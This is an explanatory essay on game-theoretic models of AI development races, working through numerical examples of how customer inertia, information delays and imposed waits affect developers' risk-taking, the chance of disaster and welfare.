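# Do market frictions make AI races safer? How slow customers, late information and delays change risk-taking and welfare

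## AI races, frictions and what it means to be better off

An AI race is a competition in which AI developers gain from being ahead and can get ahead by accepting more risk, for example by shortening safety tests or releasing a system whose behaviour they do not yet understand. A friction is anything that slows or weakens the response of customers or rivals to what a developer does. Customers who rarely switch to a better product are a friction, and so is the delay before a developer learns what a rival has built. Do such frictions make an AI race safer, and do they leave the developers, or society as a whole, better off?

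Whether market frictions make AI races safer depends on the friction. Slow customers seem to help. *A Game of Competition for Risk* (Abraham, 2023) found that market frictions lower the average risk that competing firms take and raise their total reward. Late news about rivals usually does harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) showed that less timely information leads firms to push a dangerous technology further, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that firms have more trouble sustaining mutual restraint when their progress stays hidden until they deploy it. These results come from mathematical models that differ in whom a disaster hurts and whose gains they count, so the conclusions depend a good deal on those definitions.

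### Why a developer takes risks it would avoid alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. Each can be careful or hasty. A careful developer never causes a disaster, while a hasty one has a one-in-five chance of causing one that destroys the market for both. If the two make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one is hasty, its product is ahead and wins 8 of the 10. The numbers are illustrative.

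A developer with no rival would do better here by being careful, which earns 10, than by being hasty, which earns 8 on average. With a rival, the payoffs change. Each cell below gives A's expected payoff (the average over good and bad luck), followed by B's.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1.6, 6.4 |
| **A is hasty** | 6.4, 1.6 | 3.2, 3.2 |

If B is careful, A earns an average of 6.4 by being hasty (a four-in-five chance of winning 8) and 5 by being careful. If B is hasty, A earns an average of 3.2 by being hasty (half the market multiplied by 0.64, the chance that neither developer causes a disaster) and 1.6 by being careful. A earns more by being hasty in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both are therefore hasty and earn 3.2 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

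The hasty pair is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is a prediction about where self-interested players will settle, and that outcome may be bad for them.

Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. In Abraham's game, the riskier of two surviving firms takes the whole prize, so a firm that knew its rival's exact level of risk would take slightly more, and the rival would then want to do the same. The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each firm picks its risk level at random, with probabilities that the other firm cannot exploit.

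*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race, which is the temptation in the table, into a contest part, a hazard externality and discounting. The contest part is the business that A takes from B. When A turns hasty against a careful B, it wins 3 of B's customers and accepts an expected disaster loss of 1.6, for a net gain of 1.4. B loses those 3 and a further 0.4, because a disaster caused by A might destroy the rest of B's business. That 0.4 is the externality, a loss that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Discounting means that a firm gives less weight to later payoffs, which adds to the temptation when the customers come now and the disaster, if any, comes later.

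Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can push real AI companies into a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each thinks cooperating is against its own interest. The first company to develop a system may be able to keep its methods secret, lock in users who find it hard to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent. They also conceded that being first may be worth little, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that companies would then be under less pressure to cut corners.

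They also asked why drug companies, which value speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI developers face less of all three. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

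Not every race is a dilemma in each round. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns more in every round from unsafe development than from safe development, whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn only 1 each. The danger comes from a separate risk of a setback, which applies only to a player who wins the race or ties for first.

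### The remarks at Davos

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the leading AI developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described their own position in similar terms at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. A Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, but he added that a pause by one company or one country would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

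Hassabis and Amodei also discussed the pace of AI development on stage together, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Hassabis thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good but said it would require coordination. Amodei, who expected very powerful AI within a year or two, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

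Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* called this a prisoner's dilemma. It may be one, but the remarks also fit a stag hunt, a milder game in which each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Suppose a lone hasty developer wins only 6.1 of the market instead of 8. Haste against a careful rival then earns 4.88, less than the 5 from staying careful, while care against a hasty rival earns 3.12, less than the 3.2 from also being hasty. It is therefore an equilibrium for both developers to be careful, and another for both to be hasty.

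Trust alone can solve a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be careful. In the original table, which is a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because even a developer certain that its rival will be careful gains by not being careful itself. Amodei's worry about enforcement sounds like the dilemma. Hassabis's answer fits either game, since a developer in a dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone.

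The matter has since become more pressing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei publicly advocated slowing the development of AI capabilities in September 2026, and that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If these companies do want to slow down, it helps to know which features of their market make that easier or harder.

### Four things that can be slow

Demand friction, whose strength is written τ, means that customers respond weakly to differences between products, so a small lead wins only a little extra business. Customers may find products hard to compare, or may not think the difference is worth the trouble of switching. Suppose that a lone hasty developer wins only 5.5 of the market in the table. Against a careful rival, haste then earns 4.4 and care earns 5. Against a hasty rival, haste earns 3.2 and care earns 3.6. Care is now the better choice whatever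 the rival does, so the developers no longer face a dilemma.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, low exposure to a partner who does not reciprocate, little advantage from exploiting one who does, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Demand friction improves two of these conditions, because it reduces both the gain from exploiting a careful rival and the loss to a careful developer whose rival does not reciprocate.

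An observation lag is the time between a developer's action and its rival learning of it. The lag has no effect in a game played once, but it can be decisive when the game is repeated, because a developer can punish only what it has noticed. Suppose A and B play the original game repeatedly, a disaster costs them only that round's income, and each promises to be careful for as long as the other is. A developer that breaks the promise earns an extra 1.4 a round until its rival finds out. After that both are hasty, and it earns 1.8 a round less than if both had kept the promise. If the lag is one round, a single round of retaliation cancels the gain. If the lag is ten rounds, the developer gains 14 before retaliation starts, and cancelling that takes eight rounds, or longer if the developer discounts the future.

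A deployment lag, L, is the time during which a new capability exists inside a firm but is neither public nor in use. Like an observation lag, it hides the capability from rivals, but it also delays the developer's own reward, because a system that nobody outside the firm can use wins no customers. An observation lag can also occur without a deployment lag. A developer that halts its research has nothing to launch, but its rival may still be slow to notice the halt, even if both firms release every finished system immediately.

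A compulsory wait is a delay that a rule or agreement imposes on every developer before a release or a further step of development. Customers and rivals may still react as quickly as before. If everyone complies, no developer falls behind a competitor by waiting, so the usual objection to slowing down alone doesn't apply. But the design of the rule matters a great deal. A rule that delays releases but lets development continue in private also lengthens the deployment lag, so it combines a delay that may help with one that may hurt.

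### Private failure and shared disaster

A private failure hurts only the firm that fails. For example, a bank that offers savers too high an interest rate may collapse while its competitors stay in business. A shared disaster ends every developer's payoffs, whoever caused it. Abraham's game is about private failure, because the firm that fails incurs a penalty and a surviving rival can still collect the reward. Both models by Fudenberg and Koh are about shared disaster.

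The payoffs in the table are for a shared disaster. If each hasty developer still had a one-in-five risk of disaster but failed alone, a surviving firm would inherit the failed firm's customers. A careful developer facing a hasty one would then expect 3.6 instead of 1.6, because one time in five it would end up with the whole market. Two hasty developers would expect 4.8 each instead of 3.2. Haste would still be the better choice for each, so the dilemma would remain, but it would lower the pair's combined payoff by only 0.4, compared with 3.6 under shared disaster.

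A risk can also be partly personal and partly collective. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a number γ, from 0 to 1, for the fraction of its payoff that a safe developer loses when an unsafe one causes a disaster. The risk is personal at γ = 0 and collective at γ = 1. A careful developer with a market share of 2 and a rival that causes a disaster one time in five would expect a payoff of 2 × (1 − 0.2γ), which falls from 2 to 1.6 as γ rises from 0 to 1. The careful developer never inherits its rival's customers in this version, so it gains nothing from the rival's disaster even when the risk is purely personal.

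Models that unfold over time describe danger by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes, given that none has struck yet. At a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. A discount rate works similarly. At 5% a year, a profit of 100 due in ten years is worth 100 × e^(−0.5) today, or about 61. When both rates apply, the exponents add, and the same profit is worth 100 × e^(−0.7), or about 50. A steady profit π that lasts until disaster has a total value today of π/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate and λ is the hazard rate. At the rates above, a profit of 1 a year is worth 20 without the hazard and about 14.3 with it. For a firm that counts only its own profits, a constant risk of disaster therefore has the same effect as a somewhat higher discount rate.

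### Better off for whom?

The joint payoff is the sum of the racing firms' payoffs. Total welfare also includes the gains and losses of customers and everyone else, so the two can move in opposite directions. As Askell and colleagues point out, a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but mostly good for their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving such problems.

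The table shows only the developers' joint payoff, which is 10 when both are careful and 6.4 when both are hasty. Suppose customers gain 4 if both are careful. If both are hasty, better products arrive sooner and customers gain 14 unless a disaster occurs. Total welfare is then 14 under care and about 15.4 under haste, so the race harms the firms but raises total welfare. Now suppose a disaster also costs outsiders 20. Total welfare under haste falls to about 8.2, and a slower race would be better for the firms and for everyone else taken together.

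A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, particularly if no court or regulator makes them pay for it. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that firms in their model care about a disaster only because it would reduce their profits. They note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took some of society's losses into account.

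A rise in the firms' joint payoff is therefore weak evidence that a friction is good for society. The firms might be earning more because a disaster has become less likely, or because customers are stuck with a worse or more expensive product. Critics of government action to slow AI make a similar complaint, that it could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

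## When customers respond weakly to a lead

The claim that weak customer response lowers risk comes from a game that Abraham designed with banks and insurers in mind. Two firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each picks a probability of failure, r₁ for firm 1 and r₂ for firm 2. Taking more risk makes a firm's offer more attractive, as when a bank pays savers a higher interest rate or an insurer cuts its premiums. Each firm then fails or survives independently of the other. A firm that fails incurs a penalty P. If both survive, the riskier firm takes the whole prize. If only one survives, it takes the prize regardless of how much risk it took.

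Firm 1's expected payoff is

u₁ = r₂(1 − r₁) − P·r₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)·W

r₂(1 − r₁) is the chance that only the rival fails, P·r₁ is the expected penalty, and (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) is the chance that both firms survive. W is firm 1's share of the prize when both survive, which is 1 if it took more risk than its rival, ½ if they tied, and 0 if it took less.

Two firms that take no risk earn 0.5 each, which is the highest total possible because there is only one prize. But either firm can earn more by taking a small risk while the other takes none. Suppose the penalty P is 1 and firm 1 raises its risk to 1% while firm 2 stays at zero. Firm 1 now wins whenever it survives, so its expected winnings are 0.99. After subtracting an expected penalty of 0.01, its payoff is 0.98, almost double what it earned before.

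### Why the firms choose at random

Abraham proved that no pair of fixed risk levels is an equilibrium. If one firm takes more risk than the other, it can lower its risk slightly and still be ahead. If both take the same risk, short of certain failure, either can take slightly more and win outright instead of sharing. If both take so much risk that failure is certain, each would rather take no risk and lose nothing.

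At P = 1, the firms' risk levels would cycle. Taking slightly more risk than a rival whose risk is r yields a payoff of about 1 − 2r. Taking no risk yields r, because a firm that takes no risk wins only if its rival fails. Taking slightly more risk is therefore better until r reaches one third. Above that, a firm does better to drop to zero risk. Its rival can then cut its own risk almost to zero and still be ahead, and both firms start raising their risk again.

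In equilibrium, each firm picks its risk at random between zero and an upper limit. The probability density at risk level x is proportional to 1/(1 − x)³. When P = 1, the limit is 0.382, and risks close to it are more than four times as likely as risks close to zero.

Abraham found the average risk by calculus, but there is a shorter route. Write r̄ for the average. Every risk level that a firm uses in equilibrium must earn it the same, or it would drop the worse ones. Zero is one of those levels, and it pays r̄, the chance that the rival fails. So each firm's payoff equals r̄. The payoffs also have to add up. Somebody collects the prize unless both firms fail, which has probability r̄², and each firm pays P with probability r̄. Half of the total is therefore

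(1 − r̄²)/2 − P·r̄

Setting this equal to r̄ and solving gives

r̄ = √((P + 1)² + 1) − (P + 1)

At P = 1, average risk and payoff are both √5 − 2, or 0.236. The firms earn less than half of the 0.5 they would get by cooperating, and there is a 42% chance that at least one of them fails. With no penalty, average risk rises to 0.414 and the upper limit to 0.586 (the paper prints 0.356, which doesn't match its own formula). The firms still stop well short of certain failure, because a firm that fails can't collect the prize.

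Abraham also solved the game for more than two firms. With three firms and P = 1, average risk is 0.260, each firm's payoff is only 0.068, and the chance that at least one firm fails rises to about 59%. As the number of firms n grows, average risk eventually falls towards 1/(nP), because most firms have little hope of winning and take almost no risk. A few still take risks of up to 1/(1 + P).

### Replacing the step with a curve

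In the game so far, the tiniest extra risk wins every customer. Abraham considered that realistic for a call for bids, where one buyer takes the best offer, but not for a market in which many people judge products imperfectly. To represent such a market, Abraham replaced the all-or-nothing W with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

W = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/τ))

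The payoff with friction is then, in full,

u₁ = r₂(1 − r₁) − P·r₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/τ))

The friction parameter τ is the width of the curve. If both firms survive, a firm that took 10 percentage points more risk than its rival wins 88% of the prize at τ = 0.05, 73% at τ = 0.1 and 55% at τ = 0.5. As τ shrinks to zero, the curve turns back into the step.

Economists had long used this curve to model contests. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it to wars, lawsuits and lobbying, where each side spends resources to win a prize. Hirshleifer argued that the curve suits conflicts with imperfect information and places of refuge, in which the weaker side need not lose everything. If the curve is flat enough, both sides can spend nothing and split the prize, and neither gains by starting a fight. In one example, the prize is worth 100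 and each side keeps 50.

The same kind of peace is possible in Abraham's game, and it is easy to find how much friction it takes. Start with both firms at zero risk, and let one of them add a single percentage point. It expects to lose 0.01 × P in penalties, and 0.01 × ½ because it forfeits its half of the prize when it fails. In return its share of the prize rises by 0.01/(4τ), since the slope of the curve at its centre is 1/(4τ). The extra risk doesn't pay if

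τ ≥ 1/(4P + 2)

When P = 1, the threshold is 1/6. Larger steps are no better, because the curve flattens as the lead grows, while the loss from each further point of risk does not fall.

### A worked case with a penalty of 1

The figures in this table are not in Abraham's paper. They follow from its payoff formula with P = 1.

| Friction τ | Prize share from 10 points more risk, if both survive | Average risk | Payoff of each firm | Chance that at least one fails |
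|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.236 | 0.236 | 42% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 0.177 | 0.307 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 70% | 0.133 | 0.358 | 25% |
| 0.15 | 66% | 0.044 | 0.455 | 9% |
| 1/6 or more | 65% or less | 0 | 0.500 | 0% |

At τ = 0.15 both firms choose the same definite level of risk. To find it, set the gain from a little more risk equal to its cost when both firms stand at r:

(1 − r)²/(4τ) = P + (1 + r)/2

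The solution is r = 0.044, which gives each firm a payoff of 0.455. Neither firm gains by choosing a different level of risk. For instance, a firm that dropped to zero risk would get 0.452.

At τ = 0.1 the same equation gives r = 0.2 and a payoff of 0.28, but this is not an equilibrium because the equation only rules out gains from small changes in risk. A firm that cuts its risk to zero earns 0.295, since it collects the prize when its rival fails, which happens one time in five, and still wins 12% of it when the rival survives. The equilibrium is again random, but much simpler than before. Each firm takes no risk about 6% of the time and a risk of 0.188 the rest of the time, for a payoff of 0.307. Firms switch from definite to random choices at a τ of about 0.107.

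Later work on Hirshleifer's contest found a similar pattern. *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) proved that two equal rivals have exactly one equilibrium, in which they use a finite number of spending levels, always including zero. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) extended the uniqueness proof to unequal rivals and to other S-shaped curves. These theorems don't cover Abraham's game, where a firm can also lose the prize by failing. Equal rivals in Hirshleifer's contest never settle on the same positive level of effort, whereas Abraham's firms do when τ is between about 0.107 and 1/6. As both firms take more risk, the chance that both survive to be compared shrinks, so a lead is worth less and they can stop raising their risk partway.

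Most of the improvement in the table comes within a narrow range of τ. At τ = 0.1, a firm that takes 10 points more risk wins 73% of the prize, and the chance that at least one firm fails is about one in three. At τ = 1/6, the same lead wins 65%, and no firm takes any risk. To apply the result to a real market, one would need to measure customers' response to a small lead quite accurately and also know P.

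The form of the friction matters too. Suppose half the customers are loyal and split evenly between the firms, moving to the survivor if their own firm fails, while the other half always choose the riskier offer. At P = 1, average risk then falls from 0.236 to 0.137 and each firm's payoff rises from 0.236 to 0.353, so this friction also helps. But it never brings risk to zero. Even if nine in ten customers are loyal, average risk is still 0.032, because a tiny lead wins all the others. In Abraham's version, the firms stay at zero risk because a tiny lead wins almost no customers.

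*How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that contestants try less hard when the noise in the ranking becomes more dispersed in a precise sense. A rise in the variance of the noise is not enough to guarantee this, although economists commonly assume that noisier rankings reduce effort. By analogy, whether restraint can last in a market depends on the slope of customers' response when products are nearly equal, so it isn't enough to know that the market is noisy overall.

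### How Abraham computed the general result

Abraham's finding that friction lowers average risk and raises total reward comes from a computer search over many combinations of penalty, friction and correlation, not from a derivation by hand. The paper uses regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* as a simple way for players to learn from experience.

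After each round, a player who uses regret matching calculates how much more it would have earned in total if it had taken a different action every time it took the one it has just chosen. It then switches to better actions with probabilities proportional to those missed gains, and otherwise repeats the same action. Suppose a firm has just chosen a risk of 0.2. If it would have earned 6 more by replacing every past choice of 0.2 with 0.1, and 2 more by replacing them with 0.15, it is three times as likely to switch to 0.1 as to 0.15.

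Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone plays like this, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players act as if a referee had privately advised each of them what to do and nobody could gain by ignoring the advice. Correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium but also others, so the method could in principle have found outcomes that independent firms could not reach. Abraham therefore checked with a separate solver, which found only one correlated equilibrium in nearly all the settings tried. In the few exceptions, the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward was also a Nash equilibrium.

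For the main experiments, Abraham used 500 possible risk levels and 2,000 iterations, and gave the two firms alternating levels so that they could never tie. A finer version of the same method reproduced the known exact answer for the frictionless game at P = 1. The numerical work looks sound, and its results point in the same direction as the worked case.

Abraham also noticed that, for a given penalty, total reward falls along a nearly straight line as average risk rises. This follows from the calculation that gave r̄. With independent failures, each firm's payoff is (1 − r̄²)/2 − P·r̄ with or without friction, because friction affects only how surviving firms divide the prize. The line is almost straight because the r̄² term is small. Lower risk and higher reward are therefore a single finding, since the model fixes the size of the prize and firms must be better off whenever friction lowers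 average risk.

### Penalties that backfire

A higher penalty for failure lowers risk, but without friction it makes the firms poorer. Raising the penalty P from 1 to 2 cuts average risk from 0.236 to 0.162. But because the penalty for each failure doubles, the expected penalty rises from 0.236 to 0.325 and the payoff falls to 0.162. As P grows without limit, the firms become very safe, but expected penalties take up almost the whole prize and leave them with almost no payoff.

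With enough friction, the effect reverses. At τ = 0.1, raising P from 1 to 2 lifts each firm's payoff from 0.307 to 0.5. The higher penalty lowers the threshold 1/(4P + 2) from 1/6 to 1/10, so both firms choose zero risk and never incur the penalty. Abraham's experiments showed the same reversal in markets with high friction. They also showed that friction adds more to total reward when penalties are high, because firms have more lost payoff to recover. Moving from no friction to the threshold adds 0.086 to each firm's payoff at P = 0, 0.264 at P = 1 and 0.338 at P = 2.

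The penalty P in this game is a pure loss to the firm. If P were a fine, the state would receive the money, so the fall in the firms' earnings would overstate the loss to society. If P stands for the costs of bankruptcy, nobody receives the money.

### Failures that come together

Firms in the same industry often fail for the same reason, such as a fall in markets where they have all invested. Abraham added a correlation ρ between the two firms' luck. It ranges from −1, where one firm's bad luck is the other's good luck, to +1, where they share the same luck. Each firm still chooses its own probability of failure.

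Without friction and at P = 1, Abraham's formulas give an average risk of 0.25 for ρ = −1, 0.236 for independent failures and 0.213 for ρ = +1. The firms' payoffs equal these risks, because a firm that takes no risk has an expected payoff equal to the probability that its rival fails. Firms therefore take less risk and earn less as their failures become more positively correlated. A firm gains less from surviving when its rival tends to survive on the same occasions, and nobody collects the prize when both fail.

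Friction can reverse the effect of correlation on payoffs. At τ = 0.15, both firms choose a risk of 0.05 and earn 0.45 when ρ = −1, compared with a risk of 0.044 and earnings of 0.455 when failures are independent. With independent failures, the saving in penalties now outweighs the loss from the rare occasions when the prize is wasted. Abraham's results section reports a similar reversal, with correlation reducing total reward in efficient markets but sometimes increasing it in noisy ones. The paper's conclusion instead describes the reversal as one in risk-taking, which doesn't match the results.

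Abraham's policy discussion suggests that friction has little effect on the equilibrium when failures are negatively correlated, but for payoffs this depends on the penalty P. It can be true when P is close to zero, since firms with opposite luck then earn nearly 0.5 each without any friction. At P = 1, however, enough friction raises their payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. The threshold for zero risk is the same for every correlation, because a firm can't fail at the same time as a rival that never fails.

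### From banks to AI developers

Abraham's own two applications are financial. The first was a European proposal to ban the commissions that banks and insurers pay to advisers who sell their products. If a ban made products easier to compare, τ would fall, returns to customers might improve, and financial firms might take more risk. Abraham cautioned that a ban could also have the opposite effect by cutting some customers off from advice. The second was a French proposal to make life insurance policies easier to transfer between insurers. Abraham expected insurers to respond by taking more risk, and left open whether savers would gain.

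For the same reason, firms have a motive to create friction. Abraham pointed out that when risks are positively correlated, banks can benefit from customer loyalty or from withholding information, at their customers' expense. The total reward does not include the customers' losses.

The assumption that customers reward risk may be the most doubtful one when applied to AI developers. It is plausible where risk means releasing a more capable system sooner, but some failures drive customers away. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a curve of the same family to divide a commercial prize among AI labs, but it rewards earlier arrival instead of higher risk. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled competing firms that build services on another company's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice.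 Accidents cost these firms money, and firms with lower costs take business from their rivals. Competition generally led them to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The chance to win a rival's customers therefore makes firms more careful in Tsoy's model, though it makes them reckless in Abraham's. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, so both results can be right about different risks.

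Abraham's friction is also noise in customers' choices, not delay. Firms and customers each choose once, and a wide curve means that many customers pick the less attractive offer. Customers who all move to the leader after six months are a different case. A patient firm could value their business nearly as much as if they had switched immediately, and might be nearly as tempted to get ahead.

The result also depends on failures being private, meaning that a failure hurts only the firm that fails. Without friction, a firm that takes no risk earns a payoff only when its rival fails, so it would earn nothing if that failure were a disaster for both firms.

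## How the reward for being ahead sets the risk

Demand friction also lowers risk when one firm's failure ruins its rival, and it makes more difference there than when failures are private. A small change to Abraham's game shows why. Keep the logistic curve for dividing customers, but suppose that if either firm fails, both earn nothing, and that there is no further penalty. This variant is not Abraham's. It is a simplified calculation for comparison. Firm 1's expected payoff is then the chance that both firms survive multiplied by its share of the prize:

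u₁ = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/τ))

Suppose both firms stand at risk r and one of them adds a tiny amount ε. Its own chance of survival falls from 1 − r to 1 − r − ε, so it loses a fraction ε/(1 − r) of its expected payoff. Its share rises from ½ by ε/(4τ), a proportional gain of ε/(2τ). The loss and the gain balance when 1 − r = 2τ. For τ below ½, the equilibrium risk is therefore

r = 1 − 2τ

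Both firms survive with probability (2τ)² and then split the prize, so each has an expected payoff of 2τ². Once τ reaches ½, neither firm takes any risk.

| Friction τ | Prize share from 10 points more risk, if both survive | Risk taken by each firm | Chance of disaster | Payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 73% | 0.80 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 55% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

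The firms have no need to choose at random. For any given risk taken by the rival, a firm's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls, so if small changes don't pay, large ones don't either. (Certain failure by both is technically an equilibrium too, because a firm facing certain disaster can't affect its own payoff.)

Under shared disaster, risk climbs towards 1 and the firms' payoffs fall towards zero as τ shrinks towards zero. In Abraham's game with no penalty, where disaster is private, average risk is only 0.414 even without friction, because a cautious firm can still profit from a reckless rival's failure. Under shared disaster it can't, so it must match the rival's risk to earn much. Friction therefore raises payoffs more under shared disaster. Increasing τ from almost zero to ½ lifts the firms' joint payoff from near zero to 1, compared with a rise from 0.83 to 1 in Abraham's game.

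The level of friction that removes all risk is the same in both versions, because at zero risk no firm fails and leaves its customers to a rival. If each firm also loses an amount D in a disaster, zero risk becomes an equilibrium at τ = 1/(4D + 2), which is Abraham's threshold with D in place of P. Firms with more of their own to lose in a disaster therefore need less friction to be safe.

### Deciding when to stop

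Abraham's firms choose a risk level once, but an AI developer keeps deciding whether to go further and can sometimes see what its rival has decided. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit per unit of time rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

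The hazard rate depends on the frontier, the level of the more advanced firm. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, as if disaster struck when the frontier crossed some unknown threshold. Once both firms stop developing it, the hazard disappears, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If a firm that earns 100 a year and discounts the future at 5% stops developing now, its future profits are worth 2,000. A little more development that would raise its profit by 1% for good is worth 20. If that development carries a 0.6% chance of disaster, the expected loss is 12 and the firm should go on. If the chance is 1.5%, the expected loss is 30 and it should stop. The gain and the loss are both proportions of the same 2,000, so the firm's size and discount rate cancel out. The firm only has to compare the proportional growth of its profit with the hazard rate.

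To write this as a formula, let π(x, y) be the profit of a firm at technology level x whose rival is at level y, and let λ(x) be the hazard rate when the frontier is at x. A firm whose rival has stopped at y should itself stop once

∂ log π(x, y)/∂x ≤ λ(x)

The left-hand side is the proportional growth of the firm's profit as its own technology advances. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that this growth falls relative to the hazard as the firm pulls ahead, so each firm has one best place to stop.

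The stopping ceiling T^R is the lowest level at which a firm following this rule would stop if its rival had stopped at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh described T^R as the stopping point of a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the gain from continuing, so it stops only when even that overestimate is too small to justify the danger.

If each firm sees the other's stop immediately, no equilibrium takes the frontier above T^R. Suppose firms A and B have both reached T^R. If A stops, B knows that A will never advance again, so B only has to decide whether a lead over A is worth the danger. At T^R it isn't, so B stops too. A can therefore end the race by stopping, and it does worse by continuing, because further progress wouldn't be worth the danger even if B stood still. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each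 one that stops knows that the others will see it and face the same choice.

Stopping together below the ceiling is harder because a firm whose rival has just stopped gains by going further, so neither can trust a plan to stop at the same moment. Fudenberg and Koh showed that when the firms start below a finite ceiling, either both stop exactly at T^R, or one stops early and the other continues alone to a higher level that is still below T^R.

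In equilibrium, the frontier is also never lower than the point where a monopolist would stop developing the technology. A monopolist here is a firm whose rival is stuck at the starting level, and it would continue for as long as its profit grew faster than the hazard. The proof assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from further progress. Competition can therefore push the frontier beyond what a monopolist would choose, though a monopolist also accepts some danger.

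The assumption that firms can't restart is a strong one for AI, since a company that pauses training can resume it. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledged that the ceiling need not hold if firms can restart. Threats to resume might then sustain a race beyond T^R, but they might also lead firms to stop well below it. In the model, the danger also depends only on the leader. If every active developer added to the danger, the first to stop would make it safer for its rival to continue. The ceiling would then depend on the lower hazard that a lone developer creates.

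### A contest for customers, in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh's leading example, which they call a score contest, connects the ceiling to demand friction. A firm at technology level x earns its share of the market multiplied by A₀e^(βx), so more advanced technology is worth more even if no customer changes supplier. With technology levels x₁ and x₂, firm 1's share is

1 / (1 + exp(−γ(x₁ − x₂)))

This is the curve from Abraham's game, with technology in place of risk and γ in place of 1/τ. A small γ means strong demand friction. At γ = 1, a firm that is one unit ahead wins 73% of the market, and at γ = 0 the firms split it evenly however far ahead one of them is. The hazard rate rises with the frontier as λ₀e^(κx).

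When the firms are level, one that advances alone sees its profit grow at the rate β + γ/2. The β comes from better technology, and the γ/2 comes from customers who leave the rival. For a hazard that starts below this growth rate, setting the two equal gives

T^R = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

Adding up the hazard on the way to the ceiling gives (β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ, so the chance of a disaster before the firms reach it and stop is

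1 − exp(−(β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ)

The table applies these formulas to one of Fudenberg and Koh's sets of values, β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. The last column is an added calculation that uses a discount rate of 10% and a scale on which two firms that never begin developing share a total of 10.

| Share sensitivity γ | Floor | Ceiling T^R | Chance of disaster by the ceiling | Joint payoff if both stop at the ceiling |
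|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 58% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 94% | 4.8 |

At γ = 1, a race to the ceiling leaves the firms worse off than if they had never started. For every γ in the table, they would do best by stopping together at 1.01, which still carries a 22% chance of disaster. The extra γ/2 that tempts each firm to advance is profit taken from the other, so it adds nothing to their combined profit when both advance. Weak customer response removes that temptation, and the firms then have a reason to advance only as far as is best for them jointly.

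The firms may stop below the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh computed an equilibrium in which one designated firm always stops first. For moderate γ, the other stops with it at the ceiling. Once γ exceeds about 1.8, the first firm stops earlier and the second continues but also stops below the ceiling, so the last row of the table overstates the danger in that equilibrium. The floor also falls when γ is large, because a firm far ahead of its rival already has nearly all the customers and can win few more by advancing.

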